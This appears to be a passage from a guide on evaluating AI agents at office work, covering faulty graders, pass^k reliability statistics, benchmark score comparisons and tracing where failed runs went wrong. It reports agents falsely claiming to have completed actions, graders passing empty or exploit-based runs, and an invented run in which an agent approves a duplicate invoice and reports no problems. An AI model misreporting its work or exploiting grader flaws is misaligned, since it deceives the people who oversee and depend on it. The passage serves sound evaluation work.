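| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high reasoning effort | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no setting listed | 22.1% |

A month earlier, in January, Ritchie and colleagues had reported that the best model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, completed about 60% of their Corecraft tasks. The same model is second in the February table, with a score of 29.7%, so the difference has to come from the tests.

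The tasks differ because Surge AI has added new ones since Ritchie and colleagues used 150. The choice of tasks can matter a lot. Mehta and colleagues also list a lower score for GPT-5.2, 24.77%, on an earlier set of tasks kept out of training. They don't give the reasoning effort for that score, though, so the tasks may not account for the whole difference.

The grading rules may differ too. In January, a model judge used detailed rubrics to decide whether a run had produced the correct final answer or completed the action. Ritchie and colleagues do not state that a run had to meet every criterion. If it could miss a minor one and still pass, the same work would score higher under the January rules. The published figures do not show how much of the gap comes from the tasks and how much from the grading. To find out, someone would have to grade the same trajectories under both rules.

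### When the grader is wrong

A faulty grader can also cause a low score. The UK AI Security Institute has so far rebuilt ten of TheAgentCompany's tasks and found problems with many of the original graders. Some compared the agent's answer with a fixed string of text and failed correct answers over small differences in formatting. The grader for a task about marking an exam required results that the brief did not mention, and another grader applied very stringent criteria. The institute kept the original graders for comparison and wrote improved ones for these cases. For a database exercise, a model judge replaces the original check for an exact match between files. Graders written in code are more predictable than model judges, but they can make the same mistake every time.

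Answer keys contain ordinary programming mistakes. *WorkBench Revisited*, a follow-up by the team that built the 2024 office test WorkBench, reports several in the original test. The key for requests about "the last N days" was off by one day. In all ten tasks that involved sending an email, agents that copied the text faithfully were marked wrong because the brief and the key represented line breaks differently. Other tasks asked the agent to assign work to the person with the fewest or most tasks, but the search returned at most five tasks and no tool listed the staff, so the agent could not succeed. Trying to solve these assignment tasks by hand with the agent's tools would have exposed the problem.

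Such faults are common even in well-known tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which agents work by typing commands. The auditors found 28 tasks that needed repair, roughly a third of the test. In 57% of these, the instructions did not match the check. In 43%, the task depended on something outside the test, such as a web page or software package, that had since changed. Some tasks had more than one fault.

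Graders can also pass agents that should fail. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier finding that τ-bench, a test of customer service, counted empty responses as successes. This can happen when the agent should refuse a request. An agent that does nothing leaves the records as a correct refusal would, so a grader that checks only the records cannot tell the two apart.

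Bellibatlu and colleagues looked for faults in the tools themselves, which most graders don't check. Across four tests, they examined 34 tools that change records and confirmed seven defects. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, one tool adds mobile data to a customer's line. Its description limits it to active lines, but the code that should check this is switched off. When the researchers tried it on a suspended line, the tool added the data and billed the customer $80. They then built runs that used this fault. The grader passed the agent for topping up suspended lines, but failed it once they had repaired the tool. None of the test's reference solutions triggers the fault, so it may have had little effect on published scores.

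MedAgentBench simulates hospital records. When an agent asks to add something to a patient's record, the software replies that it has carried out the request but leaves the record unchanged. The paper explains this simplification, but the agent doesn't know about it. The grader checks only whether the agent sent the right request. An agent that reread the record to check its work would find the addition missing and might reasonably send the request again.

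### Checks to run before trusting a grader

Before the first real run, the author can write some responses by hand and give them to the grader. For the compatibility task, they might look like this:

| Response | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The checked solution | Meets all ten criteria |
| The same solution in different words, with "$40.00" for "$40" | Meets all ten |
| An empty reply and no tool calls | Fails criteria 1 to 6 |
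| The solution with an extra cost of $50 | Fails only criterion 5 |
| The out-of-stock motherboard, with an extra cost of $25 and a total of $485 | Fails criteria 4, 5 and 6 |
| The solution plus a claim to have updated the order | Fails criterion 7 |
| The solution after the agent has changed the order | Fails criterion 8 |

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues do something similar for each criterion. The criterion's author grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the response so that the correct verdict is reversed and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the words "his heart" as a violation. The criterion's author fixed this by defining alliteration more precisely.

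A colleague who did not write the task should then try it with only the brief and the agent's tools. If the colleague reaches a different answer, either the brief is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. The tester should also call every tool that changes records and check the records afterwards, since a tool may report success without making the correct change.

Handwritten responses are tidier than real ones, so a person should also grade a sample of real runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Banerjee and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with people's on 108 saved decisions. The tester should count false passes and false failures separately, because a false pass can put an unreliable agent into the job, while a false failure may only delay a good one.

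Some faults will appear only after many runs. If every agent fails the same criterion, the tester should read the criterion before blaming the agents. After repairing a grader, the tester should regrade all the saved trajectories and give the test a new version number so that nobody compares the old scores with the new ones.

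## Running each task many times

A test with perfect graders can still mislead if it runs each task only once, because the same agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. A model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a simulated customer may phrase the same answer differently from one run to the next. Even with the random choice switched off, small differences in how a busy server does its arithmetic can change what the model writes. If Barres and colleagues had run their television agent only once, it would have looked either safe or unsafe, depending on luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that published scores too often come from a single run, and that few papers state how many runs they used.

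### At least once, or every time

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of completing a task on every run, and no run affects another. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is called pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that all k runs succeed is called pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k":

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all of them. With one run, both equal the agent's success rate, p. With more runs, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Researchers already used pass@k for programming, where automatic checks can pick out an attempt that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, which an agent has to do properly every time.

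The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate both figures from the runs. Say an agent completes the motherboard task in three of five runs. Five runs make ten possible pairs. Both runs succeed in three of those pairs and both fail in one, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10 and the estimate of pass@2 is 9/10. With c successes in n runs, the general estimates are:

pass^k: C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

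C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The tester calculates the figure for each task and then averages over the tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that putting the observed success rate straight into pᵏ overestimates pass^k on average. An observed rate above the true one raises the estimate more than a rate equally far below lowers it. For example, if an agent's true chance of success is 80%, its true pass^5 is 33%, but a tester who calculates it this way from ten runs will get about 41% on average.

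As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the formulas hold only if the tester resets the simulated company between runs.

### Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time

An erratic agent and a steady agent can each succeed in 80% of their runs. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing each task, while the steady agent always completes four tasks in five and never completes the fifth.

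| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |

These are the two extremes. Any agent that averages 80% has a pass^5 somewhere between 33% and 80%.

The steady agent is usually easier to deploy. If it fails on every request that involves a gift card, the company can send those requests to a person and let the agent handle the rest. A developer can also reproduce the failure and try to fix it. The erratic agent may fail on any request, so a person has to check everything it does, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

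This only works if the company can recognise in advance which tasks the steady agent will fail. If it fails whenever an order has some rare fault in its records, nobody may notice until afterwards, and trying again won't help the customer. The erratic agent can be the better choice when there is an easy, dependable check and nothing takes effect until the work passes it. It could redo a draft report until the draft passed, but retrying a refund might pay the customer twice.

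Pass^5 measures the chance that an agent completes the same task in all five attempts, not the chance that the next five customers all get good service. Those customers will mostly bring different tasks, and over five tasks drawn at random, both agents have the same 33% chance of completing all of them. The steady agent's advantage is that people can learn which tasks it will fail.

### Thinkingbox: 507 tasks, 20 runs each

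Real agents fall between the extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on Thinkingbox, the Microsoft simulation in which an agent claimed to have added a quiet-room request. Its 507 tasks come from five invented businesses: an online retailer, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a digital bank and a consulting firm. GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer or employee and gives some facts only if the agent asks. Code checks the final database, and a run fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra.

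Claude Opus 5 had the best average, completing 66.5% of its runs. But it completed only 241 of the 507 tasks (47.5%) in all 20 runs. If it had had the same 66.5% chance of success in every run, independent of the others, it would have completed only about 0.03% of the tasks (0.665²⁰) every time, which is less than one task. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks.

| Model | Average success | Tasks completed every time | Sometimes | Never |
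|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, have average scores within a percentage point of each other, but Astra completed more than three times as many tasks on every attempt as Kimi-K3 did. Astra is much more consistent, but a company that looked only at the averages would have seen no reason to prefer either model.

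Faulty tasks may explain some of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never completed, but not most of them. Kimi-K3 completed all but 31 tasks at least once, so it must have completed at least 75 of those 106. Opus 5's failures were also partly concentrated by type of business, with an average score of 80.7% at the retailer and 50.0% at the hotel company.

The counts in the table are safer to compare than the published pass^20 scores, which seem to be calculated in different ways. Li and colleagues say they use the shortcut, which gives GPT-5.4 a score of 30.6%, although it completed only 25.2% of tasks every time. Opus 5's published score of 47.53%, however, is its share of tasks completed every time. Li and colleagues also count technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed runs, so one bad connection in 20 runs removes a task from the "every time" column. The test is more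 lenient in other ways, since the simulated people always cooperate and, in 477 of the tasks, the grader doesn't check what the agent tells them.

Some results vary much less. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes three runs of Opus 5 on 45 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 5 completed 35 or 36 tasks (about 80%) each time. Across the 135 task-by-task comparisons between pairs of runs, the outcome differed in six. An erratic agent with an 80% chance of completing each task on every run would have differed in about 43.

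### Four parts of reliability

An agent that completes a task 20 times in a row may still fail it when a customer words the request differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, drawing on how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other fields define it. Its twelve measures all run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

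Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is:

C_out = (2p − 1)²

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. A second part, C_traj, compares which kinds of action the agent takes in different runs and in what order. A third, C_res, falls as costs and times vary more from run to run. The consistency score is the average of the three:

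R_con = (C_out + C_traj + C_res) ÷ 3

Robustness is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when conditions change:

R = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

An agent that drops from 80% to 60% when someone rewords the requests scores 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this score separately for reworded requests, faulty tools and changed data formats, and average the results.

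Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence helps a person anticipate failures. With c as the agent's confidence between 0 and 1, and y as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is:

R_pred = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent loses 0.81 on a failed task if it was 90% sure of completing it, but only 0.09 if it was 30% sure. Two other measures separate the reasons for a poor score. Calibration measures whether the agent completes about 80% of the tasks on which it is 80% confident. Discrimination measures whether it is more confident about tasks it completes than about tasks it fails. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and completes 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check.

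Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm this could do:

R_saf = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

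### What the study did and found

The study ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two tests. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require skills such as browsing the web and reading files. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, cut to 26 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

Each model ran every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness in the model's choice of words. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In other runs, software injected faults such as time-outs into tool calls with 20% probability, or changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules, such as the requirement to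 verify a customer's identity.

Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

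Most models handled faults and changed formats well, yet some lost a lot of accuracy when a request was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models could not have raised their accuracy by skipping the tasks they were least sure of. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to do so. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

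The result for injected faults may be too favourable. In the published outline of the code, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments worked this way, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reached the agent as failures. A company whose systems often go down should test with more faults than that.

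The formula for outcome consistency also makes progress look slower than it is. An agent that fails every run of every task scores a perfect 1, while a more useful agent that completes each task half the time scores 0. This may partly explain why small models looked so consistent. Testers should read the consistency score alongside the success rate, or use pass^k, which gives no credit for failing every time.

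Rabanser and colleagues list other limits. They used only two tests, with one scaffold for each, and relied on a model to judge safety. Their choice of measures and way of combining them are partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) add in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that anyone who claims a system is reliable has to state what counts as a failure and under which conditions the claim holds. The claim also needs evidence from the exact configuration in use. If the company changes the model, the prompt or a tool, it has to repeat the affected tests.

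### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making agents more capable isn't yet enough to make them reliable, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tests and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. They accept that a perfect agent would be automatically consistent and could be fully confident without ever being wrong. Until agents are perfect, two of them can have the same accuracy while one fails on a fixed set of tasks and the other fails unpredictably. High accuracy on a test's own wording also doesn't show how an agent performs when the wording changes.

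The reply is right about current agents, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 shows. But the objection gets stronger as scores rise, because an agent's pass^k can't be lower than its average success rate raised to the power k. An agent that averages 80% could have a pass^5 anywhere from 33% to 80%, while one that averages 99% must have a pass^5 of at least 95%. A high enough average therefore shows that an agent can repeat its successes, but not how it handles new wordings or broken tools, or how much damage it does in the remaining 1% of runs.

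### How far off a score can be

Repeated runs show how an agent varies on the tasks in the test. The company also wants to know how it would do on similar tasks that the test left out. If the tasks are a random sample of the job, a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. With one run per task, the usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ M)

Here p is the score and M is the number of tasks. In about 95% of such tests, the true success rate will lie within this margin of the score. A score of 61% on 150 tasks has a margin of about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 69%. A score of 69.6% on 56 simulated workdays has a margin of about 12 points. The tester needs four times as many tasks to halve a margin.

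Running the same tasks again helps less than one might expect. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts:

variance = (V_tasks + V_runs ÷ N) ÷ M

V_tasks measures how much the chance of success varies between tasks, V_runs measures how much results vary between runs of the same task, and N is the number of runs per task. With 150 tasks and one run per task, the erratic and the steady agent both have a margin of 6.4 points. With ten runs per task, the erratic agent's margin falls to 2.0 points, but the steady agent's stays at 6.4, because repeating a task it always passes or always fails adds no information. On Thinkingbox, Opus 5's average still had a margin of about 3.7 points after 10,140 runs, so its 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.4 could easily be chance.

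A common mistake is to count repeated runs as separate tasks. In a made-up example with 20 tasks run 20 times each, Milletarì and Kundu show that treating the results as 400 separate tasks makes the standard error 2.9 times too small.

The margin also doesn't correct for a biased choice of tasks, such as keeping only those that the best models often fail.

A perfect record on one task can mislead too. An agent that has an 80% chance of completing a task has about a one-in-three chance of completing it five times in a row. After 20 runs without a failure, a failure rate of up to about 14% is still plausible. If a mistake on one task would be serious, the tester should run that task far more often than the others.

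When two agents take the same test, comparing their results task by task can tell the tester more than checking whether their margins of error overlap. Suppose one agent completes 92 of 150 tasks and the second completes 101. If their results differ on only 15 tasks, the second agent completed 12 of those and the first completed 3. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. If their results differ on 49 tasks, the split is 29 to 20, and one at least that uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies this comparison, known as McNemar's test, to whether an agent completes each task on every repeat. A company can use it to check whether a new version of its agent has become more dependable.

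## What current agents score, and why the scores differ

In late 2026, the best agent completes 97.7% of the tasks in WorkBench, the 2024 office test. In *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), which places agents in a simulated software organisation, the two leading models complete fewer than 8% of their assignments. Either figure alone would lead a manager to expect far too much or far too little of an agent.

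Most other tests fall between the two. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates whole workdays. EnterpriseOps-Gym, from the software company ServiceNow, has agents change business records. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranks them on this test in *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026). GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers specialist professions, and its latest scores come from *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents produce documents, slides and spreadsheets. The score for DAYJOB: Tax comes from Surge AI's *Benchmarks*.

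| Test | Date of result | What the agent gets | Grading | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | 2026 | One office request | Comparison with an answer key | 97.7% of tasks |
| Corecraft | Late 2026 | One request from an employee of a retailer | Every criterion in a rubric | 80.5% of tasks (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| ORGWorld | December 2026 | A nine-hour workday with duties, a project and colleagues | Every duty done and nothing prohibited | 69.6% of days (Claude Fable 5.2) |
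| CoworkerBench | November 2026 | A job in an organisation, with no task assigned | Every check, by a model judge | 68.2% of tasks on a single run, 50.0% on all three (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Thinkingbox | 2026 | A customer or employee who gives some facts only when asked | Exact final state of the database | 66.5% of runs (Claude Opus 5) |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Late 2026 | A detailed request | Every check on the final records | 51.1% of tasks (Claude Fable 5) |
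| Revenue Bench | December 2026 | An informal sales request and a changing database | Full completion | About 30% of tasks |
| GDPx | November 2026 | A specialist assignment in one of 11 fields | All or nothing in finance and law | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 2026 | A request and the files for it | Partial credit, or zero if the file is unusable | 17.91 out of 100 (GLM-5.2) |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Late 2026 | Client files and incomplete instructions | At least 95% on a rubric | 10.8% of attempts (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
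| SWE-CoWork | November 2026 | A brief handover note and 26 colleagues | Hidden software tests | Under 8% of assignments |

The testers used different models and units, so the table doesn't rank the tests by difficulty. Even the same agent can score very differently on different tests. Zhou and colleagues tested an agent that ran on the model Kimi K2.6 and could both click through programs and write code. It scored 77.58 on the office tasks in OSWorld, an older test of operating a desktop computer, and 13.77 on OmegaUse-OfficeVal. When they removed its ability to write code, its score fell by about 9 points on OSWorld and to 0.78 on OmegaUse-OfficeVal.

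Four features of a test explain much of the variation in scores: how much detail the brief gives, how many systems and people the work involves, how long the agent must keep track of its obligations, and how strict the grading is.

### How much the brief states

In EnterpriseOps-Gym, the request can contain nearly everything the agent needs. In one sample task, the agent has to prepare for an audit. It creates a folder with four documents, whose contents are described in the request, and shares it with two auditors until 28 February. It then marks two technical incidents as resolved but not closed, and deletes an old budget report. Claude Opus 4.8 did all this in 12 tool calls. Artificial Analysis runs the test in "oracle" tool mode, which usually means the agent gets the right tools for the task and doesn't have to find them among hundreds of others.

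The brief in DAYJOB: Tax leaves much more to the agent. Surge AI spread 1,789 files over 50 assignments, about 36 each, and the client may not know which problems to raise, so the agent has to work out what the assignment is before doing it.

These two tests differ in too many ways to show what the brief alone contributes. Two experiments directly varied the information agents received. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), agents met 76.7% of criteria in an environment that an expert had prepared for the task, and 68.0% when they had all the materials an employee in that job could see. Picking out the relevant files is part of the work, so a tester who supplies only those files has done some of the work for the agent.

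Xuan instead gave two models the complete requirements at the start, so the models no longer had to collect them from colleagues. The share of software tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments.

### How many systems and people are involved

EnterpriseOps-Gym covers eight areas of work, with 164 database tables and 512 tools. When Artificial Analysis launched its ranking in July 2026, success rates were 58% for email and 53% for file storage, but only 28% for IT support and 26% for human resources. Artificial Analysis attributes the low scores to the policies that govern work in those two areas. Adding another system to a task may therefore make it much harder if every change in that system has to follow a procedure, but only slightly harder if the agent just has to save a file there.

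A model can also be strong in one system and weak in another. In July, GPT-5.5 came third overall and first in customer service, but 20th of 28 models on tasks in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. A company that plans to use an agent for customer service should look at the customer service score before the overall one.

Working with other people adds a different kind of difficulty. Barres and colleagues divided the checks in CoworkerBench into two kinds. An agent can pass the technical checks, such as whether it has the figures right, alone with what it has. The organisational checks, such as whether it may promise those figures to a customer, depend on its relationship to others. Agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. On tasks with both kinds of check, the three strongest agents had passed every technical check in 79% of their failed runs.

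This is better evidence than a comparison between two tests, because the same agents faced both kinds of check in the same tasks. But Barres and colleagues deliberately kept the technical side easy, so the size of the gap partly depends on how they wrote the tasks. In a job with difficult calculations, the technical score would be lower too.

### A whole workday in ORGWorld

ORGWorld simulates 56 companies, each for one nine-hour workday. The agent uses nine business systems and works with 15 simulated colleagues. It also has a company handbook, which contains 29 documents according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

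The agent handles routine requests according to the company's procedures and also runs a project that involves several departments. Only colleagues can do the project's subtasks, so the agent has to ask them in time, continue with the routine work while it waits, and return to the project when they reply. New events during the day change what is most urgent. For example, the agent might ask the finance department for a figure in the morning, handle a dozen other requests, and then need to notice in mid-afternoon that the figure never came.

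When the simulated workday ends, code checks the business outcomes, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited. The day counts only if the agent met every required responsibility and took no prohibited action. An agent that finished the project and answered every request but one would get no credit for that day. Wong also used expert review and tests of whether the days were solvable, which make it less likely that agents failed because a task was impossible.

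Wong tested 18 models. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Thirteen models solved 11 or fewer (under 20%). With so few days, the difference between the top two models could be luck, but the difference between them and those 13 is too large to be luck.

All-or-nothing grading probably exaggerates this second gap. An agent that gets each of 20 independent duties right 98% of the time completes all of them on 67% of days, while one that gets each right 92% of the time does so on 19%. Two agents that are almost equally good at single duties can therefore end up at opposite ends of the table. The low score is still the relevant one for a company that wants to leave an agent alone all day, because somebody would have to find the missed duty.

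Other tests also suggest that scores fall when agents must keep track of more work for longer. In the CORPGEN experiment, all three agent systems completed a smaller share of their tasks as the load rose from about 12 tasks to 46. On OmegaUse-OfficeVal, both agents and people scored lower on tasks that took people longer.

Task length alone doesn't explain the differences, though, since a short request with strict rules can evidently be harder than a long day of manageable requests. The median task in OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, yet *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports that Simular's agent Sai scored 73%. ORGWorld's best score is also higher than EnterpriseOps-Gym's, although the leader on EnterpriseOps-Gym needed only 6.5 turns per task on average. The newer model on ORGWorld may account for some of that gap.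 But Artificial Analysis has since added GPT-6.2 Astra to its ranking, at least at low and medium effort, and Claude Fable 5 still leads with 51.1%.

### How strict the grading is

When Claude Fable 5 took the lead on EnterpriseOps-Gym, it passed 79% of individual checks but only 51% of tasks. There was the same kind of gap on Revenue Bench.

All-or-nothing grading is only as strict as its checks. For the audit task, Artificial Analysis lists checks that both incidents are resolved, that the folder exists and holds exactly four files, and that the auditors can view it. An agent that added a fifth file would score zero. But none of the listed checks covers what the documents contain, when the auditors' access expires, or whether the old budget report is gone. An agent could therefore pass these checks with four empty documents in the folder.

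OmegaUse-OfficeVal has much more detailed grading. Practitioners proposed 1,715 tasks from their own work, from which experts selected 100. People needed an average of 2.32 hours for each. Code first checks whether the agent's file opens and can be edited, and then goes through about 20 weighted items per task. Some items earn points, while others deduct points for damage that the user would have to repair. The score for a task is:

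score = U × max(0, points earned − points deducted) ÷ points available

U is 1 if the file passes every usability check and 0 otherwise. If 20 points are available and U is 1, an agent that earns 12 points and loses 4 for overwriting a table scores 8/20, or 0.4. If the file doesn't open, U is 0 and the agent scores 0.

The best model, GLM-5.2, averaged 17.91 out of 100, while people averaged 27.79. Zhou and colleagues had interviewed these workers, tested them on sample tasks and paid them for both speed and quality. At least two people did each task, and only the best result counted. Even so, they scored zero on 29% of the tasks. Either many tasks were too hard for junior staff, or the checks were harsher than most employers would be. Either way, the model's score as a share of the human score, 64%, is more informative than its raw score. The model cost $1.48 and took about half an hour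 per task, compared with $6.86 and 2.3 hours for a person. Zhou and colleagues tested only five Chinese models from around the middle of 2026, so today's best agents would probably score higher.

An agent's set-up can also change its score. In Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed 35.8% of EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks and GPT-6.2 Sol 22.0%, while Noeri's own specialised system completed 50.4%. Noeri sells such systems and, judging by its margins of error, tested on far fewer tasks than the 1,117 Artificial Analysis used. Its 50.4% therefore doesn't show that its system matches the 51.1% at the top of the public ranking.

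### Tasks chosen because they are hard

*GDPx* (2026) reports low scores largely because of the tasks it includes. Kan, Megalaa and Patel set out to cover the fields in which they expect companies to pay for the strongest models, including chip design, law, finance and biology. They left out government, real estate and insurance. Fourteen specialist data companies supplied the 206 tasks. SemiAnalysis presents the tasks' difficulty as an advantage, because a test that current models can nearly complete can't measure the next ones.

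When GDPx appeared at the start of November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12.0%. Headlines saying that no agent scores above 12% date from then. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

Strict grading lowers the scores further. In finance and law, tasks earn no partial credit by default, and almost every model scored zero at launch. To tell the models apart, Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that gives partial credit in those two fields. This second ranking leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended), because safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks there. The main ranking counts blocked tasks against the model. That is reasonable for a company that needs the work done, but it makes the model look less capable than it is.

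GDPx has about 19 tasks per field, so a single task can move a field's score by around 5 points. A bank shouldn't choose a model based on its finance score, and an ordinary accounts department has even less reason to.

CoworkerBench's tasks are much more ordinary, but Barres and colleagues also kept only those that at least one of four models had failed at least once. WorkBench has the opposite problem because it is too easy for current models. A score of 97.7% now shows mainly that an agent can handle simple requests, which is still useful to know about a cheap model.

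### Choosing a test for an accounts assistant

Suppose a company wants an agent to work as an accounts assistant. The agent would match suppliers' invoices to purchase orders, ask colleagues about missing paperwork, enter approved invoices in the accounting program and prepare a month-end summary. A manager would release the payments.

The four features apply to this job. An invoice arrives by email with no instructions, so the agent has to know the company's rules. The work involves at least three systems, plus suppliers, buyers and a manager. A question sent on Monday may not get an answer until Thursday, and the invoice has to wait. One payment to the wrong bank account matters more than twenty untidy descriptions, so the checks on amounts, payees and approvals have to be pass or fail, but the layout of the summary can earn partial credit.

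DAYJOB: Tax is the closest test in the table by subject. But a tax adviser interprets the law for a client's particular circumstances, while an accounts assistant mostly applies rules set by others, so the score of 10.8% probably understates how well agents would do an accounts assistant's job. Calculation may not be the main obstacle, since Barres and colleagues cite a comparison from October 2026 in which AI outperformed junior accountants.

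ORGWorld is closer in structure, with its handbook, routine requests, colleagues and interruptions, but Barres and colleagues count only one occupation in it, so an agent that does well there may still handle invoices poorly. The company could add two narrower tests. Surge AI's HANDBOOK.md checks whether agents follow a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and changes the handbook for every task so that a model can't memorise it. OmegaUse-OfficeVal covers the spreadsheet for the monthly summary.

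The company should look up the exact model it can afford, because the best score in a table is of little use to a buyer of the tenth-best model. On ORGWorld, most models solved fewer than one day in five. Public scores can do little more than narrow the choice to two or three models. To choose between them, the company needs tasks made from its own invoices, including a few awkward ones, such as a bill the supplier has already sent under another number.

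## Sorting the failures

A test score doesn't show why an agent failed, so someone has to read the trajectories of the failed runs and sort them by cause. An accounts assistant might fail 24 of 60 tasks mostly because one tool is poorly described, in which case a developer can rewrite the description. Another assistant with the same score might keep approving bills it should have questioned, and the company may not want it to handle payments at all.

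### Finding where a run went wrong

In the invented run below, a paper supplier has billed the company twice for the same $1,840 delivery, first as invoice 2190 and then as invoice 2207. Invoice 2190 is already in the accounting program. The agent should hold invoice 2207 and tell the manager, the only person who can remove an invoice from the payment list.

| Step | What the agent did | Could it still pass? |
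|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice 2207, which refers to purchase order 518 | Yes |
| 2 | Found order 518, for the same amount | Yes |
| 3 | Searched the accounting program for "2207", found nothing and concluded that the bill was new | Yes |
| 4 | Asked the buyer whether the paper had arrived, and the buyer promised to check | Yes |
| 5 | Approved the invoice without waiting, which put it on the payment list | No |
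| 6 | Read the buyer's reply that the paper had arrived but the bill looked familiar | No |
| 7 | Reported that it had entered the invoice and found no problems | No |

The reader starts at the top and asks at each step whether a perfect colleague taking over at that point could still finish the task. Here the answer changes from yes to no at step 5. If the tester saved the records at each step, they can check this by restoring the copy from just before step 5 and having a person continue from there. They can then repeat this with the copy from just after step 5.

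The mistake began earlier, though, at step 3, when the agent searched for the invoice number. A search for the order number would have brought up invoice 2190. In a task that only asks a question, such as how many refunds there were in July, the agent can correct itself until it sends the answer. The last step is then always the one that makes success impossible, so identifying it doesn't help explain the cause. For each failure, it therefore helps to record both the earliest mistake that the agent never corrected and the step after which it could no longer pass. If they are far apart, the agent had time to catch the mistake. In this run, it could have done so just by waiting for the buyer.

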